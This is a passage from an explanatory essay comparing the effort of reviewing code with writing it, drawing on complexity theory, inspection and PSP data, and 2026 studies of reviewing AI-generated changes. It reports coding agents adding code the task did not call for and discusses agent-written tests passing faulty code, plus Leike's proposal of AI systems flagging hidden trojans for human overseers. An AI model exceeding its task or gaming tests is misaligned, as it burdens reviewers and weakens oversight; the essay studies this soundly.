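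Another commenter there said writing might be easier because an author can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever they are given. A related example from the earlier thread is the semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes. Generating one is easy, but verifying that a large number is semiprime is very hard because you would have to factor it. Someone who multiplied 83 by 97 knows that 8,051 is semiprime, while someone who receives only the product has to find the factors. The author of a program can have a similar advantage over its reviewer.

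Authors can also pass on what they know. If the person who sends 8,051 includes its two factors, the recipient has almost nothing left to do. Several commenters on Wentworth's halting example pointed out that in complexity theory "verify" means checking a proof of the answer, and that his generator hadn't supplied one. One commenter noted that whether a program computes a given function is unsolvable in general, but a computer can easily check a proof that it does. A buyer could therefore demand a proof with every program and send back any proof that was too hard to check.

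Somebody still has to produce the proof and formally specify what the program should do, which Wentworth expected to be at least as much work as writing the code. The proof shows only that the code matches the specification, which may itself be wrong, according to teaching material from the University of Cambridge.

### Finding, confirming and ruling out faults

In the comments on Wentworth's first post, the commenter who had suggested sending programs back conceded that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. A defender has to check everywhere for a weakness that an attacker can hide in one place. But the commenter thought it quite easy to verify a correct claim that some code has a security problem. People use "verification" for both tasks, and often for finding the problem too.

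| Task | What settles it | Difficulty in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a reported fault | An input on which the program goes wrong | Low if the report includes the input and the right result is known |
| Finding a fault | The same input, but the reviewer has to search for it | Potentially very high |
| Ruling out faults | An argument that covers every input | No method works for every program, but checking a supplied proof is easy |

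Confirming faults is central to a plan by Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, he proposed that "evaluation is easier than generation", citing P and NP as one reason. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he suggested that when one language model writes a codebase, a second could report possible bugs to a person, naming the line and an input that triggers the problem.

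Some informal evidence suggests that this works even for faults that somebody tried to hide. The commenter who defended checking claims of security problems had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful. The commenter reported that laypeople could recognise these attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. If a reviewer can't follow the explanation, the person who found the weakness can demonstrate it by attacking the program. Confirmation isn't always easy, however. Another commenter had been unable to write tests that verified some bug fixes, because a problem can be hard to reproduce even when you know exactly what it is. A fault that appears only when two customers' orders interleave in a particular way could easily be hard to reproduce.

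That commenter also raised the main objection to relying on fault reports, which is that a reviewer needs to know when no faults are left. Suppose a team fixes each fault an AI system reports until the reports stop. Either the code is now correct or the system has missed something, and the team can't tell which from the reports. Leike accepted this limit in his talk, saying that "you might not find all the problems in the code base". A reviewer could rely on the system completely only if it were perfect at finding bugs.

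Security researchers have described the same asymmetry. Bruce Schneier's post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) quotes a paper by Cormac Herley: "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse." *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, compares "this system is secure" with "all swans are white", which no number of white swans would confirm. A proof can do more than observation, but according to the same paper, it still rests on assumptions people accept from past experience.

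None of this makes reviewing harder than writing. Authors can't rule out every fault by observation either, so requiring certainty would make both jobs enormous. In the thread under Wentworth's post, one commenter claimed that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty.

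In his 2022 essay, Leike himself called it an open question whether evaluating code is easier than writing it when you aren't allowed to run it. This is the case closest to Grinberg's. Leike had in mind code that might contain a trojan, a harmful function disguised as something useful, so running it before a careful review would be dangerous. He wrote that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Most reviewers can run the code they are judging, even if they often don't.

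### Steps and minutes

A commenter on Wentworth's halting example offered a general argument that checking can't be harder than solving, because if you can verify an answer in any valid way, you can ignore the proof you received and solve the problem yourself. A reviewer can similarly discard the diff and write the change, so getting a trustworthy change never has to take much more work than writing it. But rewriting the change doesn't verify the submitted code. To do that, the reviewer would have to show that both versions behave alike on every input, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that as well.

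Complexity theory also can't predict how long a particular change will take to review. P and NP concern how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger, usually in the worst case, whereas a reviewer reads one change of a fixed size. The steps are a computer's, so no complexity class distinguishes between the programmer who built the basket page and a newcomer reading the same code.

Leike used peer review as evidence about human hours. He estimated that a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment, two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept them, which shows that a short evaluation can carry some information. But two committees that each rejected three-quarters of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of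 the time, and agreement doesn't show how many errors either committee missed. The authors and reviewers were also different people, and deciding whether to accept a paper is a much smaller task than verifying every result in it.

The Java experiment by Oertel and colleagues came closer to the right comparison, and its participants checked unfamiliar solutions much faster than they wrote their own. If checking had been much slower, the result would have been just as consistent with Rice's theorem and with what computer scientists believe about P and NP.

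## How fast people read code and what they miss

Records of how fast programmers read code go back to at least the 1970s, when reviews were usually formal inspections. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described the procedure after three years of use, mostly at IBM. A typical team had four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the code's designer, coder and tester. Each studied the material alone before the team met. At the meeting, one member paraphrased it aloud, covering every piece of logic, while the others looked for errors. The moderator wrote down each error but didn't let the team discuss how to fix it. The programmer fixed the errors afterwards, and if the fixes changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan limited meetings to two hours because teams found fewer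 errors after that.

Fagan intended preparation for understanding the code and the meeting for finding errors, which roughly matches the split between reconstructing a mental model (M) and comparing the code with its specification (C). For systems programming, such as operating system work, he suggested planning for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. At those rates, each person needs 96 minutes to understand 200 lines and 80 minutes to inspect them, so a team of four spends nearly twelve person-hours.

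Inspections of business software went much faster. At the insurance company Aetna, a team inspecting a program in COBOL, a language for business applications, prepared at 709 statements an hour and inspected at 539. At those rates, each person would have needed 39 minutes to prepare and inspect 200 statements, instead of almost three hours.

The Aetna project also provides a rough writing rate. Two programmers designed, coded and tested 4,439 statements in 46.5 programmer-days, or about two days for every 200 statements. Even five inspectors spending 39 minutes each would have used a little over three hours in total. However, the team had inspected the design before it saw the code, and the people who wrote a program normally took part in inspecting it. Much of the work of understanding the program was therefore done before the timed code inspection began.

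The design and code inspections together found 82 percent of the known errors in the Aetna program. The programmers found the rest when they tested its parts, and no more appeared in six months of use.

### The same person writing and reviewing

The Personal Software Process (PSP) allows a closer comparison because each programmer both writes and reviews the code. In its training course, programmers write a series of small programs and log every fault they find and the minutes they spend designing, coding, reviewing, compiling and testing. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of PSP data covering 371 and 246 programs. Programmers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of its faults. Review pace still mattered after the researchers allowed for the programmer's ability.

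The writing times come from Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, a dissertation on PSP data. In the last two of the course's ten assignments, participants took an average of 0.5 to 0.6 minutes per line to design a program and about the same again to code it. Applied to a change of 200 lines, the figures look like this:

| Task | Pace | Time for 200 lines |
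|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.5–0.6 minutes per line | 100–120 minutes |
| Coding | 0.5–0.6 minutes per line | 100–120 minutes |
| Review at the recommended limit | 200 lines an hour | 60 minutes |
| Review at participants' average pace | 404–581 lines an hour | 21–30 minutes |

At the recommended limit, reviewing takes 50 to 60 percent as long as coding, and 25 to 30 percent as long as designing and coding together. The comparison with coding alone suits a change whose design is already settled, such as adding another field to a form that has ten like it. For other changes, the time the author spends on design should count too. Both comparisons leave out compiling and testing, where PSP participants did much of their debugging, so they understate the time it takes to write a program.

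A rule of thumb from the PSP's early years gives a similar result. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2016) cites a 2000 report in which Watts Humphrey, who created the PSP, suggested spending about 65 percent of coding time on review. For 200 lines, that would be 65 to 78 minutes.

These programmers were reading code they had just written, so M was close to zero and they spent nearly the whole hour on C and on fixing what they found. A reviewer would therefore need at least that hour to check unfamiliar code equally well.

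The PSP data can't show how far above the floor such a reviewer would end up. In the Java experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people took about twice as long to check unseen code as their own. If the same ratio held here, reviewing somebody else's 200 lines would take two hours instead of the author's one. That is at least as long as coding them, but only 50 to 60 percent of the time for design and coding. The saving would disappear if an unfamiliar reader needed 200 to 240 minutes, more than three times as long as the author. This might happen with concurrent code or an obscure part of an old system, but it seems less likely with small, self-contained programs like the ones in the course. The participants in the Java experiment also found fewer faults in the unseen code despite the extra time, so a review as thorough as the author's would probably take more than two hours.

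### What the extra minutes buy

Most PSP participants reviewed much faster than the recommended limit, and they missed more faults than slower reviewers did. In Paulk's data, reviews faster than 200 lines an hour found 42 to 49 percent of the known faults, depending on the data set and programming language, while slower reviews found 52 to 65 percent.

Detection falls only gradually at first when reviewers exceed the conventional limit of 200 lines an hour. Paulk fitted a straight line to his largest group, 613 reviews of programs written in C. For a program of 200 lines, it predicts that a reviewer will find 41 percent of the faults in half an hour, 47 percent in an hour and 58 percent in two hours. The line can't be right for very quick reviews, because it predicts that a reviewer who spends no time at all will find 36 percent. Detection must therefore drop more steeply at higher speeds.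 In the last two assignments, reviewers found an average of 19 percent of the faults in the 28 reviews that went faster than roughly 1,000 lines an hour.

Pace is also a poor guide to the quality of any single review. In the same group of C programs, it accounted for only about five percent of the variation in how many faults reviewers found, and differences between programmers mattered far more.

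PSP participants logged the time they spent repairing faults as part of the review, so finding more faults would make a review slower even if slowness didn't help find them. But Vallespir and Nichols report that participants in a later set of courses took an average of only two minutes to fix a coding fault during review, so one or two more repairs wouldn't explain the difference between a half-hour review and a two-hour one. Careful people may still both read slowly and find more faults, which is why Kemerer and Paulk's adjustment for ability matters.

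The detection rates are probably too high. PSP records include only the faults that somebody eventually found, usually in testing, so faults that nobody found don't lower the rate. Vallespir and Nichols studied 92 engineers who took the course between 2005 and 2010, and calculated that reviews caught 62 percent of known coding faults. When they assumed that testing had found only half of the faults that reached it, the figure fell to 51 percent. Fagan's 82 percent has the same weakness, although six months of trouble-free use makes it more believable.

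The faults were also easier to find than the ones that worry reviewers today. PSP participants reviewed their code before compiling it, so some of the faults they found were slips, such as a missing bracket, that a compiler would have reported. Paulk suggests that reviewers may have caught many of these while more serious errors of logic survived until testing. Reviewers today rarely see code that doesn't compile, and they could be detecting a smaller share of the faults that remain.

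Review time therefore means little without a detection rate. An article on CMCrossroads about a large study of code reviews gives a rule of thumb of at least 50 faults per thousand lines of new code, so suppose a 200-line program contains ten. A reviewer who reads 1,000 lines an hour finishes in 12 minutes and, at Paulk's 19 percent, finds about two of them. A reviewer who takes an hour finds about five, based on the 50 percent that reviews slower than 200 lines an hour found on average in the last two assignments. The faster reviewer spends about six minutes per fault found, compared with about twelve for the slower one.

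The 12-minute review takes about a tenth of the time needed to code the program, but it leaves eight faults in place, compared with five after an hour-long review. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the comprehension argument. The hour-long review is better evidence, but a reviewer who misses half of the faults has hardly met Grinberg's standard either.

Some organisations have used this trade-off to plan their reviews. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used data from several hundred inspections and later testing to relate the effort spent per thousand lines to how well the inspection worked. Managers could then choose how much preparation to require for the quality they wanted.

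The amount of code reviewed in one sitting seems to matter as well as the pace. The article on CMCrossroads reports that reviewers found far fewer faults per thousand lines once a review exceeded 200 lines, and recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. Reviewers may get tired, which would fit Fagan's two-hour limit, but large changes may also contain fewer faults per line, for instance when a programmer renames something in fifty files. The study counted the faults that reviewers found but not the ones they missed, so it can't separate these explanations.

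### Reading compared with testing

Vallespir and Nichols compared reviewing code with testing it in the last three programs of the PSP course, where each engineer reviewed the code, compiled it and then tested it. The engineers' total review time came to about 28 minutes for each fault they removed that way, and their total testing time came to 39 minutes per fault.

The difference in time spent on each fault is much larger. A coding fault took two minutes to fix in review, compared with 14 minutes to find and fix in testing. A reader who notices a fault is already looking at the line that causes it, but after a failed test the programmer still has to trace the cause.

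Testing removed only 23 percent of the faults but took 64 percent of the time spent finding and fixing faults. However, testing could find only the faults that the reviews and the compiler had missed, which probably included the hardest cases. A programmer would also spend some time running tests even if the code contained no faults. The figures therefore support reading the code first, but they don't prove that reading is a better method than testing.

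The time spent fixing faults matters for writing as well as reviewing, because an author who skips the review has to fix them during debugging, which is part of K. At 14 minutes each, five coding faults that reach testing add 70 minutes to a program that took perhaps two hours to code. Comparing a reviewer's hour with the coding time alone leaves out this debugging time.

### What reviewers find difficult

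Formal inspection has largely given way to reviews in which one or two colleagues read a diff on their own screens. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied this kind of review at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classifying 570 review comments.

The interviewers hadn't asked about understanding code, but the developers kept bringing it up. Many called it their main challenge, and the researchers could trace complaints about scheduling or lack of time back to it. One tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time". Others struggled mainly to understand why a change was made, because its description was too short or left out some of what the author had done. Reviewers ran the code or sent emails to find out, and developers reported talking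 to the author in person in 20 to 40 percent of cases.

Of the surveyed programmers, 91 percent agreed that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 percent thought that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. Respondents described this feedback as deeper and more likely to uncover subtle faults. One programmer wrote that even after the extra time spent on unfamiliar files, "understanding isn't very deep".

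This survey finding supports the third premise of the comprehension argument, that a reviewer needs a mental model of the code. It supports the conclusion less strongly, because the survey recorded opinions rather than review times, and because a programmer who knows a file well will usually write changes to it faster too. Someone who takes three hours to review a change in unfamiliar files might have needed six to write it.

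Finding faults was the main reason for reviewing for 44 percent of the programmers, but only 14 percent of the review comments were about faults, and most of those pointed out simple logic errors such as a wrong condition. Twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making the code clearer or removing unused lines. The researchers think reviewers reported few faults because they often didn't understand the change well enough. They consider this more likely than the code having few faults left, because the programmers rated finding faults as the purpose of review that required the most understanding. Several interviewees complained about colleagues who commented on formatting because it was easy and missed real mistakes.

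A reviewer can thus write a page of sensible comments without building much of a mental model of the code. Nobody knows how many faults the reviewed code contained, however, so the 14 percent isn't a detection rate.

Google has tried to reduce the difficulty by keeping each review small. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, examined the logs of nine million reviewed changes at Google, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 others. They describe a lighter process than at other companies, with small changes and usually one reviewer. An early employee told them that Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. If that works, the time a reviewer spends asking for clearer code will shorten M for everyone who reads it later, though the time for the first review doesn't include that saving.

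In the study, more than 25,000 Google developers submitted about 20,000 changes each working day, or roughly four per developer per week. With one reviewer per change, the average developer would also review about four a week. If every change had 200 lines and reviewers kept to the PSP limit of 200 lines an hour, that would take four hours a week. Google's changes are small, so reviewing them should take less time.

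### Authors have to read too

Unlike most professional work, the PSP programs started from an almost empty file. A programmer who changes an existing system has to read a good deal of it before writing anything. Bacchelli and Bird cite a study of developers' working habits by LaToza and colleagues, who found that many of the problems developers ran into involved working out the reasons behind code and getting information from teammates. These problems arose in everyday development, so reviewers aren't the only ones who have difficulty understanding other people's code.

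As with the unfamiliar programming library, background reading needed for both writing and reviewing lowers the percentage of time that reviewing saves, but not the number of minutes. If a programmer needed an hour to read the surrounding code before either writing or reviewing the 200-line change, reviewing would take 60 to 69 percent as long as writing, up from 50 to 60 percent. Programmers new to a codebase may therefore feel that reviewing saves them little, but that impression should fade as they get to know the code.

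Writing and reviewing don't always require the same reading, though, because an author can choose a design that avoids unfamiliar code. In the discount-code example, an author who counted uses in the code that charges the customer, rather than in `order_total`, would never have needed to know that the basket page also calls `order_total`.

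## What changes when a machine wrote the code

Fagan's inspectors and the PSP programmers read code that a person had written, so at least one person had worked out how it was supposed to function. A coding agent can submit a change that no person has worked out, and the code may never have had anyone who held its theory, in Naur's sense. Reviewers often reduce M, the work of reconstructing a mental model, by asking the author, but there may be no person who can explain such a change.

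The developer who gave an agent a task may review the resulting code, or a colleague may. The developer already knows what the task was, which covers much of S, but can only ask the agent about the code. A colleague can ask the developer, who may not know the answer.

### Authors who can't explain their code

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied code review in teams at a large software company whose developers have wide access to AI tools. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and analysed 2,590 responses to a survey in July and August 2026. Roughly 240 to 320 people answered each question about how reviewing had changed since code authors began using AI.

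One interviewee complained that authors no longer look at the code they submit. When the interviewee asks why they didn't do something, the authors answer that "AI just did this and I left it like that". In the survey, 49 percent said they meet authors who can't explain or justify a change more often than before, while 26 percent said less often. Similarly, 42 percent said they spend extra time on poorly explained changes more often, and 25 percent said less often. Poor explanations may be one reason reviewers exchange 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026).

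Another interviewee used to review code less rigorously when it came from colleagues whose past code had worked, but now reviews every change as rigorously as an intern's. An author's record is a poor guide to the quality of code that the author may not have read.

Interviewees complained of repeatedly seeing the same mistakes and of authors who didn't deal properly with their comments, but survey respondents reported that both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads may run into careless authors more often.

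The clearest difference was in size. Sixty percent of respondents said they more often receive changes that are too large, while 13 percent said less often. A larger change takes longer to write by hand as well as to review, but agents sometimes add code that the task didn't call for, and a reviewer writing the change by hand would have spent no time on that code. One interviewee keeps asking authors whether they meant to include such additions, and often learns that they didn't.

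More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting a change. Interviewees explained that an agent can build a prototype so quickly that authors try out a design instead of talking about it. In the reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed, prior agreement was one thing that let a reviewer simply confirm a change, so losing it would increase M.

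A randomised experiment helps explain why an author might not know how the submitted code works. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used, for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI help. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time.

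The quiz tested reading and debugging code, which reviewers also have to do. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them alone. Programmers who write code themselves build much of their mental model of it in the same way.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from the screen recordings. In three of them, participants stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations, and averaged 65 to 86 percent on the quiz after 22 to 24 minutes of work. In the other three, average scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent and average times from 19.5 to 31 minutes. Understanding generated code may therefore take only a few minutes more than accepting it blindly, at least in small tasks. However, the assistant group had only 26 people across the six patterns,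 and they chose how to work, so the better scorers may already have been better programmers.

### Approving without understanding

People who try to change a program they don't understand usually find that out when the change fails. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate and argues that it is missing for someone reviewing an AI-generated change that has already passed its automated tests. Such reviewers have to judge for themselves whether they understand the code, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people are bad at this. In one study, students believed they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than their explanations showed.

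Spinellis doesn't test this on programmers. His point also applies to human-written changes, since reviewers could always approve one without understanding it. But a human author had to understand the change before it reached the reviewer. If an agent wrote the code and the person who submitted it only glanced at it, nobody has understood it before review.

Many programmers skip close reading. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. 99 percent had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. People who said they read more carefully reported fewer such cases. The correlation is fairly strong (−0.53), but it depends on respondents' memories and their own judgment of how carefully they read.

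Kerner (2026) reports in VentureBeat on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. The survey had 377 respondents, 325 of whom finished it. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Although 82 percent said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, 58 percent said they understand the intent but not every detail. Another 11 percent mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

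CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if managers think human reviewers are struggling. The 26 percent also leaves out everyone who was only fairly confident, so the other 74 percent don't necessarily understand AI-generated code less well. People can also be confident and wrong, as the students with the sewing machines found.

### Faulty code that looks right

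Spinellis also argues that faults in AI-generated code are harder to see. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention or an ambiguous specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author may notice them. A language model produces code by choosing probable continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look normal.

Someone Newman and colleagues interviewed described an AI-written fix that solved one problem but introduced another in the view people nearly always use to read their mail. The team noticed only after merging the fix. In the survey, 40 percent said they see subtly incorrect code more often than before authors used AI, and 26 percent said less often. Reviewers can only count the subtle faults that somebody eventually noticed, so these figures don't show what share of them reviewers catch.

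Kaufman and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well 86 Python programmers recognise an AI system's mistakes. They showed the programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right. Language models wrote the assertions, and half of them were wrong.

The researchers illustrate the difficulty with a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The model's assertion compares the numbers in pairs. It should avoid comparing a list entry with itself, but it skips every pair of equal numbers. If the list is 2, 2 and the limit is 1, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion wrongly reports an error.

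Participants accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, at roughly 4 out of 5. A session of ten assertions lasted 45 to 60 minutes, so haste is not an obvious explanation. The result supports Spinellis's worry that people can feel sure of code they have misjudged. But it can't show that an AI system's mistakes are harder to spot than a person's, because the experiment included no assertions written by people. Assertions are also denser than most code, so the result may not hold for other kinds of code.

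Another experiment kept the code the same and changed only its apparent author. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision labeled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. So if AI-written code is harder to review, the cause is more likely to be the code itself or the lack of an author to ask than the knowledge that a machine wrote it.

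Code can also work correctly and still be wrong for the codebase, for example by repeating a function that already exists. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that behave similarly. They compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the codebase and recorded the score of the closest match. The average was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's, where 1 would be a near-perfect match. Agents' changes were more repetitive, but an average of 0.29 means most of them contained nothing close to a copy.

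To notice a duplicate, a reviewer has to know about code outside the diff, as with the fault in `order_total`. Huang and colleagues ran comments on 3,858 pull requests to Python projects through software that classifies emotions, and it detected less anger and disgust in comments on agents' changes than on people's. They suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. But they didn't check whether the commenters had overlooked any duplicates, and people may instead be less inclined to get angry at a machine.

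### What makes the reviewer's work easier

Some features of AI-written code should reduce M. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares almost 800,000 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from the same short descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long, had about half as many branches, and followed more regular patterns. A reviewer therefore has less to read and fewer paths to follow.

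Some of that brevity may be a warning sign. The human-written functions came from mature codebases, and the study advises reviewers of AI-written code to look for missing validation, the checks a program makes on its input. Spolsky's two-page function had grown long because each odd line fixed a bug that somebody had run into. A new version half as long might be easier to read because it lacks those lines, and a missing check leaves no line in the diff for a reviewer to object to.

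Code that follows general conventions may also break those of a particular codebase. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that AI systems can have trouble telling which patterns to follow in a codebase that mixes old and new ones. Survey respondents were almost evenly divided on whether they now see more or fewer changes that depart from their conventions.

Reviewers can also ask an AI system to explain a change instead of waiting for the author. Of the 996 respondents who described how they use AI when reviewing, 79 percent used it to understand a change or decide where to look. Interviewees did this more often when a change was large or in an unfamiliar part of the codebase, where M is highest. In the survey, 68 percent thought AI had made their reviewing faster and 11 percent thought it had made it slower, but nobody measured their review times.

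Kaufman and colleagues added AI-written comments explaining some of their assertions, but the comments didn't improve participants' judgements overall. When a comment was inaccurate or incomplete, the odds of a correct judgement were 42 percent lower than with an accurate one. Yet these poor comments raised participants' average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. A reviewer with a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, which participants couldn't, but the chatbot's answers could also be wrong.

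Written descriptions of changes seem to have improved. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47 percent of respondents said that descriptions now lack needed context less often than before, and 20 percent said more often. This seems to conflict with the extra time that respondents spend on poorly explained changes. Perhaps agents describe at length what a change does but leave out why somebody wanted it. The Microsoft developers whom Bacchelli and Bird studied in 2013 also commonly complained that descriptions left out the reason for a change.

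*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and found that reviewers responded faster to those with better-structured descriptions. Only OpenAI's Codex regularly used headings and lists. It also tended to make smaller changes, which may explain the faster responses equally well. Differences between agents accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in the time to a reviewer's first comment, and much of that time passes before the reviewer starts reading. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were merged or closed within about 72 seconds, which leaves reviewers little time to benefit from headings.

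### How reviewers respond

Two papers from 2026 describe what reviewers do differently when they think a machine wrote the code: Rahman, Alam and colleagues' *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same four researchers. Both evidently draw on the same survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, so they don't confirm each other independently. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

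| Share of respondents who would | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because they had reasoned through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for clarification of complicated logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect tests of complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
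| Rewrite some of the complicated logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents use tests more for AI-written code but are less willing to approve a change based on them. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests. An agent that wrote `order_total` to run once per order would probably write a test that runs it once, and the test would pass. The drop in requests for clarification fits the complaints about authors who can't explain their code.

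These answers describe a shift in the kind of work reviewers do. Respondents chose about three ways of checking complicated logic for both human-written and AI-written code. They also ranked eight review activities by the time each takes, and for AI-written changes, running the code ranked higher and reading the description ranked lower. A ranking can't show whether total review time rose.

People also don't always act as they say they would. About 65 percent of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but the label made no detectable difference in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Asking respondents about both kinds of code side by side may have encouraged them to contrast the two. Their answers also concern whole pull requests, including who is accountable for them, while the experiment tested a single revision.

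Reviewers said they were selective about which AI-written changes they reviewed at all. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing respondents were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated tests. For simple cleanup, 86 percent were likely to accept a human-written change and 74 percent an AI-written one. For refactoring, which should reorganise code without changing its behaviour, the figures were 52 and 20 percent. For concurrency changes, they were only 12 and 11 percent. The wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated these gaps.

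About 65 percent would postpone or skip an AI-written pull request with a vague, generic description, and 51 percent would do so if it was very large and not split into clear parts. In a team, the person who submitted the change then has to explain it and split it up. Developers who review their own agents' output can reject a change for the same reasons, but then they have to instruct the agent again themselves.

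Most of this evidence compares reviewing AI-written code with reviewing human-written code, while Grinberg compares reviewing code with writing it. The routine change from the earlier table took 90 minutes to write and 45 to review. Suppose an agent wrote it and nobody can explain the code, so the reviewer needs 20 minutes instead of five to reconstruct the model. Suppose also that rewriting part of the logic as a check adds another ten. The review then takes 70 minutes, which is still 20 fewer than writing the change. If the reviewer also spent more than 20 minutes understanding additions nobody had asked for, writing the change by hand would have been quicker.

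## What review-time records measure and show

The minutes in that example are invented because companies don't know how long their reviewers spend on each change. Their records cover millions of reviews but consist mainly of timestamped events. An author opens a pull request, someone comments, the author uploads a new version, and a reviewer approves it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a log of this kind at Meta, the company that owns Facebook.

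Companies use these events to calculate review latency, the elapsed time from submission to decision, and pickup time, the part of that latency before anyone starts reviewing. They also count comments and rounds of exchange between reviewer and author. They rarely know the active review time, the time a reviewer spends examining the change.

Suppose a developer opens a pull request at 10 a.m. on Monday. The reviewer starts reading at 3 p.m. and posts a question at 3:20. The developer uploads a correction at 9:30 the next morning, and at 11 the reviewer looks at it for ten minutes and approves it. The log shows a latency of 25 hours and 10 minutes, two rounds and one comment. The reviewer spent 30 minutes actively reviewing, or 2 percent of the latency, but the log doesn't record that time. If the reviewer had started reading at 11:20 a.m. on Monday and taken four hours to post the question,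 the log would be identical.

Pickup time in this log is 5 hours and 20 minutes. That includes the reviewer's first 20 minutes of reading, because the platform records no activity from the reviewer until the question appears. Some companies define "review time" as the time from the first comment to the decision. Here that is almost 20 hours, and the reviewer spent nearly all of it asleep or doing other work.

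Understanding leaves even less of a trace, since an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change.

Some figures for active time measure the author's work rather than the reviewer's. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites an average of about 60 minutes that Google's developers spend actively shepherding a change from submission to final integration. This is work the author does after writing the code, such as answering comments. Someone who submits an agent's change has to do the same work, so the figure doesn't favour either side of the dispute.

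### Ten reviews a day

Latency is a poor substitute for active time because it depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose a team can review ten changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 minutes. Changes arrive at random times, some need much more work than others, and the team reviews them one at a time. A standard queueing formula then gives the average latency in days as 1/(10 − a), where a is the average number of new changes per day.

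| Changes arriving per day | Average latency | Of which waiting | Of which reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 h 36 min | 48 min | 48 min |
| 7 | 2 h 40 min | 1 h 52 min | 48 min |
| 9 | 8 h | 7 h 12 min | 48 min |
| 9.5 | 16 h | 15 h 12 min | 48 min |

Going from seven changes a day to nine increases the work by 29 percent but triples the latency, from a third of a day to a full day. A team can't use quiet hours to do work that hasn't arrived yet, so when it has little spare time, it takes a long time to clear the backlog from one busy morning.

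Latency can rise even as reviewing gets easier. If a better tool cut the average review to 44 minutes, the team could handle about 11 changes a day. But if agents also raised arrivals to ten a day, latency would be a full day, three times as long as when seven changes arrived each day and each took 48 minutes to review.

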